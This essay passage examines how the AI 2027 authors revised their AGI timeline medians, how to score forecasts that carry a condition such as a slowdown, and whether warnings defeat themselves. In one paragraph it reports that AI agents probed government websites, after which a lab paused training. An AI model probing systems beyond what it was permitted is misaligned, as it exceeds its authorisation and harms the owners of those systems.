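None of the dates expected in *AI 2027* has passed yet, so the revisions to them are changes of mind, not excuses. But in January 2026 several newspapers and magazines reported the revisions as a postponed apocalypse. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and Inc wrote in its headline that he had predicted the end for 2027. In the *AI 2027* story, extinction comes in 2030, and 2027 was the year in which some of its authors thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive.

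AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that two of its authors had given over the years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is approximate. It subtracts a year and a half from the January dates, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought them forward by that much.

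| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Journalists had compared the most likely year given in 2025 with the medians given in 2026, which made the change look larger than it was. Some had also thought the date on the project's website was Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's assumptions. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year prominently. In August 2026, Lifland still told Filan's podcast, AXRP, that one could debate whether the scenario's dates meant "the median or the mode". Observer (2026)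 reported that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match their old medians for automated coding, an earlier milestone, which they had moved to 2028 and 2030 by April.

A median can move later without any bad faith. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, the median would always lie the same distance ahead:

years to the median = ln 2 / yearly hazard rate

Each year without AGI would then push the date back by exactly one year. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in the nine months after April 2025, so he must have changed his mind about the pace as well. Forecasters who expect AGI either soon or only after decades can honestly move their dates much further. The forecaster described earlier put 45% on 2029, 15% on 2040 and 40% on 2070. If 2029 passed without AGI, her median would jump from 2040 to 2070.

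A forecast that stays the same distance ahead for decades deserves suspicion. Kokotajlo's doesn't seem to fit that pattern. His median was about ten years away in November 2020, two and a half in January 2025, five in January 2026 and about three in April 2026.

The forecasters also gave reasons based on evidence that could have supported a change in the opposite direction. In April 2026 they cited new measurements from METR and shortened their estimate of how long AI systems take to double the length of the coding tasks they can do, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Another of Kokotajlo's reasons is harder to check. He had thought that AI would need to complete three-year coding tasks 80% of the time before it could replace a company's programmers, but he lowered this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. That may be a good judgement, but it changes the threshold as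 well as the estimate of progress towards it.

The milestone changed too, from a "superhuman coder" to a slightly less demanding "automated coder". Judges should therefore score the April 2025 forecasts against the April 2025 definitions, whatever the forecasters now believe. Revising a forecast is honest if the old one stays on the record, but it becomes evasion when the forecaster asks to be judged only on the newest date.

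### Forecasts with a condition

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again and clarified that the dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. Their supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, though some of them had been assuming the opposite. If a slowdown happens, it can excuse missed forecasts made from August onwards but not earlier ones, because readers had no way of knowing about the condition then.

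To see what a condition does to a score, take a forecaster who gives a 40% chance that governments or companies substantially slow AI development before 2030. She puts the risk of a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity at 5% with a slowdown and 20% without one. Her overall risk is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

She has published four numbers, and the table gives the Brier score of each in every possible case.

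| What happens | 40% for a slowdown | 5% with a slowdown | 20% without one | 14% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, no disaster | 0.36 | 0.0025 | no score | 0.02 |
| Slowdown, disaster | 0.36 | 0.90 | no score | 0.74 |
| No slowdown, no disaster | 0.16 | no score | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| No slowdown, disaster | 0.16 | no score | 0.64 | 0.74 |

If the slowdown happens, nobody will ever observe the 2030 in which it didn't, so there is no outcome to compare with the 20%. She could have said 90% and received the same score for that part of her forecast. The log score makes this explicit. She gave "slowdown and no disaster" a probability of 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, and

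ln 0.38 = ln 0.4 + ln 0.95

The 20% appears nowhere in it.

Publishing the overall figure gives some protection against careless numbers. If she had said 90% for the case without a slowdown, her overall risk would have been 56%, and its Brier score would have been 0.31 if no disaster came. She could keep the total low only by calling a slowdown very likely, and judges can score that forecast too. Marcus Williams's 70% comes without a probability for its condition, so readers can't work out his overall risk, and a slowdown would leave nothing to score.

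Such a condition also needs a threshold. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed government websites. That month, Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, by December Amodei had published a second essay on the subject and OpenAI had agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. The newsletter also describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so the pause had not stopped new releases.

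Read literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" was already false in September, and a pause of a few weeks would cancel the forecast. A fairer rule would extend each deadline by the length of any pause, and declare the condition broken only if, say, the leading companies stop training larger models for more than six months. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has not published a rule of this kind. Its list of posts shows no new timelines forecast between 16 August and 24 November 2026. On 5 August it published proposals for pacing American AI development, so it is trying to make its own condition fail.

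Her 5% and 20% also don't show that a slowdown would cut the risk by 15 points. Governments may be most likely to act after something alarming happens, so the worlds with a slowdown might include many of the most dangerous ones. A slowdown could then help a great deal even if the conditional figures showed no benefit. To say how much she thinks a slowdown would help, she would have to estimate the risk in the same world with and without it.

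### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can make itself wrong by persuading people to act. Suppose, as before, that the risk is 20% if nobody slows AI down and 5% if somebody does, and that this time the slowdown really causes the difference. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is twice whatever risk the forecaster announces. If she announces 20%, the chance of a slowdown rises to 40% and the real risk falls to 14%. If she announces 14%, people worry less, and the real risk is 15.8%. Only one announcement *r* turns out to be correct:

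*r* = 20% − 15% × 2*r*, so *r* ≈ 15.4%

In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react, or even in which direction. At a conference in Vienna to mark von Foerster's doomsday, researchers debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it or make it worse. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports a fear that such predictions advertise a new technology's power. If a warning about AI attracts investors and pushes rival companies to move faster, the announced risk estimate will be too low instead of too high.

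Defenders of a warning who claim after 2030 that it worked would need to show that people took the action it called for, that they did so because of the warning, and that the danger would otherwise have been real. The last is the hardest to show, because a successful slowdown removes the evidence that it was needed. Some evidence can survive from earlier stages. If a warning leads a company to adopt a safeguard, its engineers can test the same model with and without it and record how often the model does something dangerous. The comparison would show whether the safeguard changed something or was never needed, though not whether the model could have killed anyone.

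Forecasters who want people to act on their warnings should publish two estimates of the risk, one assuming the action is taken and one assuming it isn't, because neither estimate depends on how many people listen. Only one of them can be checked against what happens, and if the warning succeeds, it will be the lower one.
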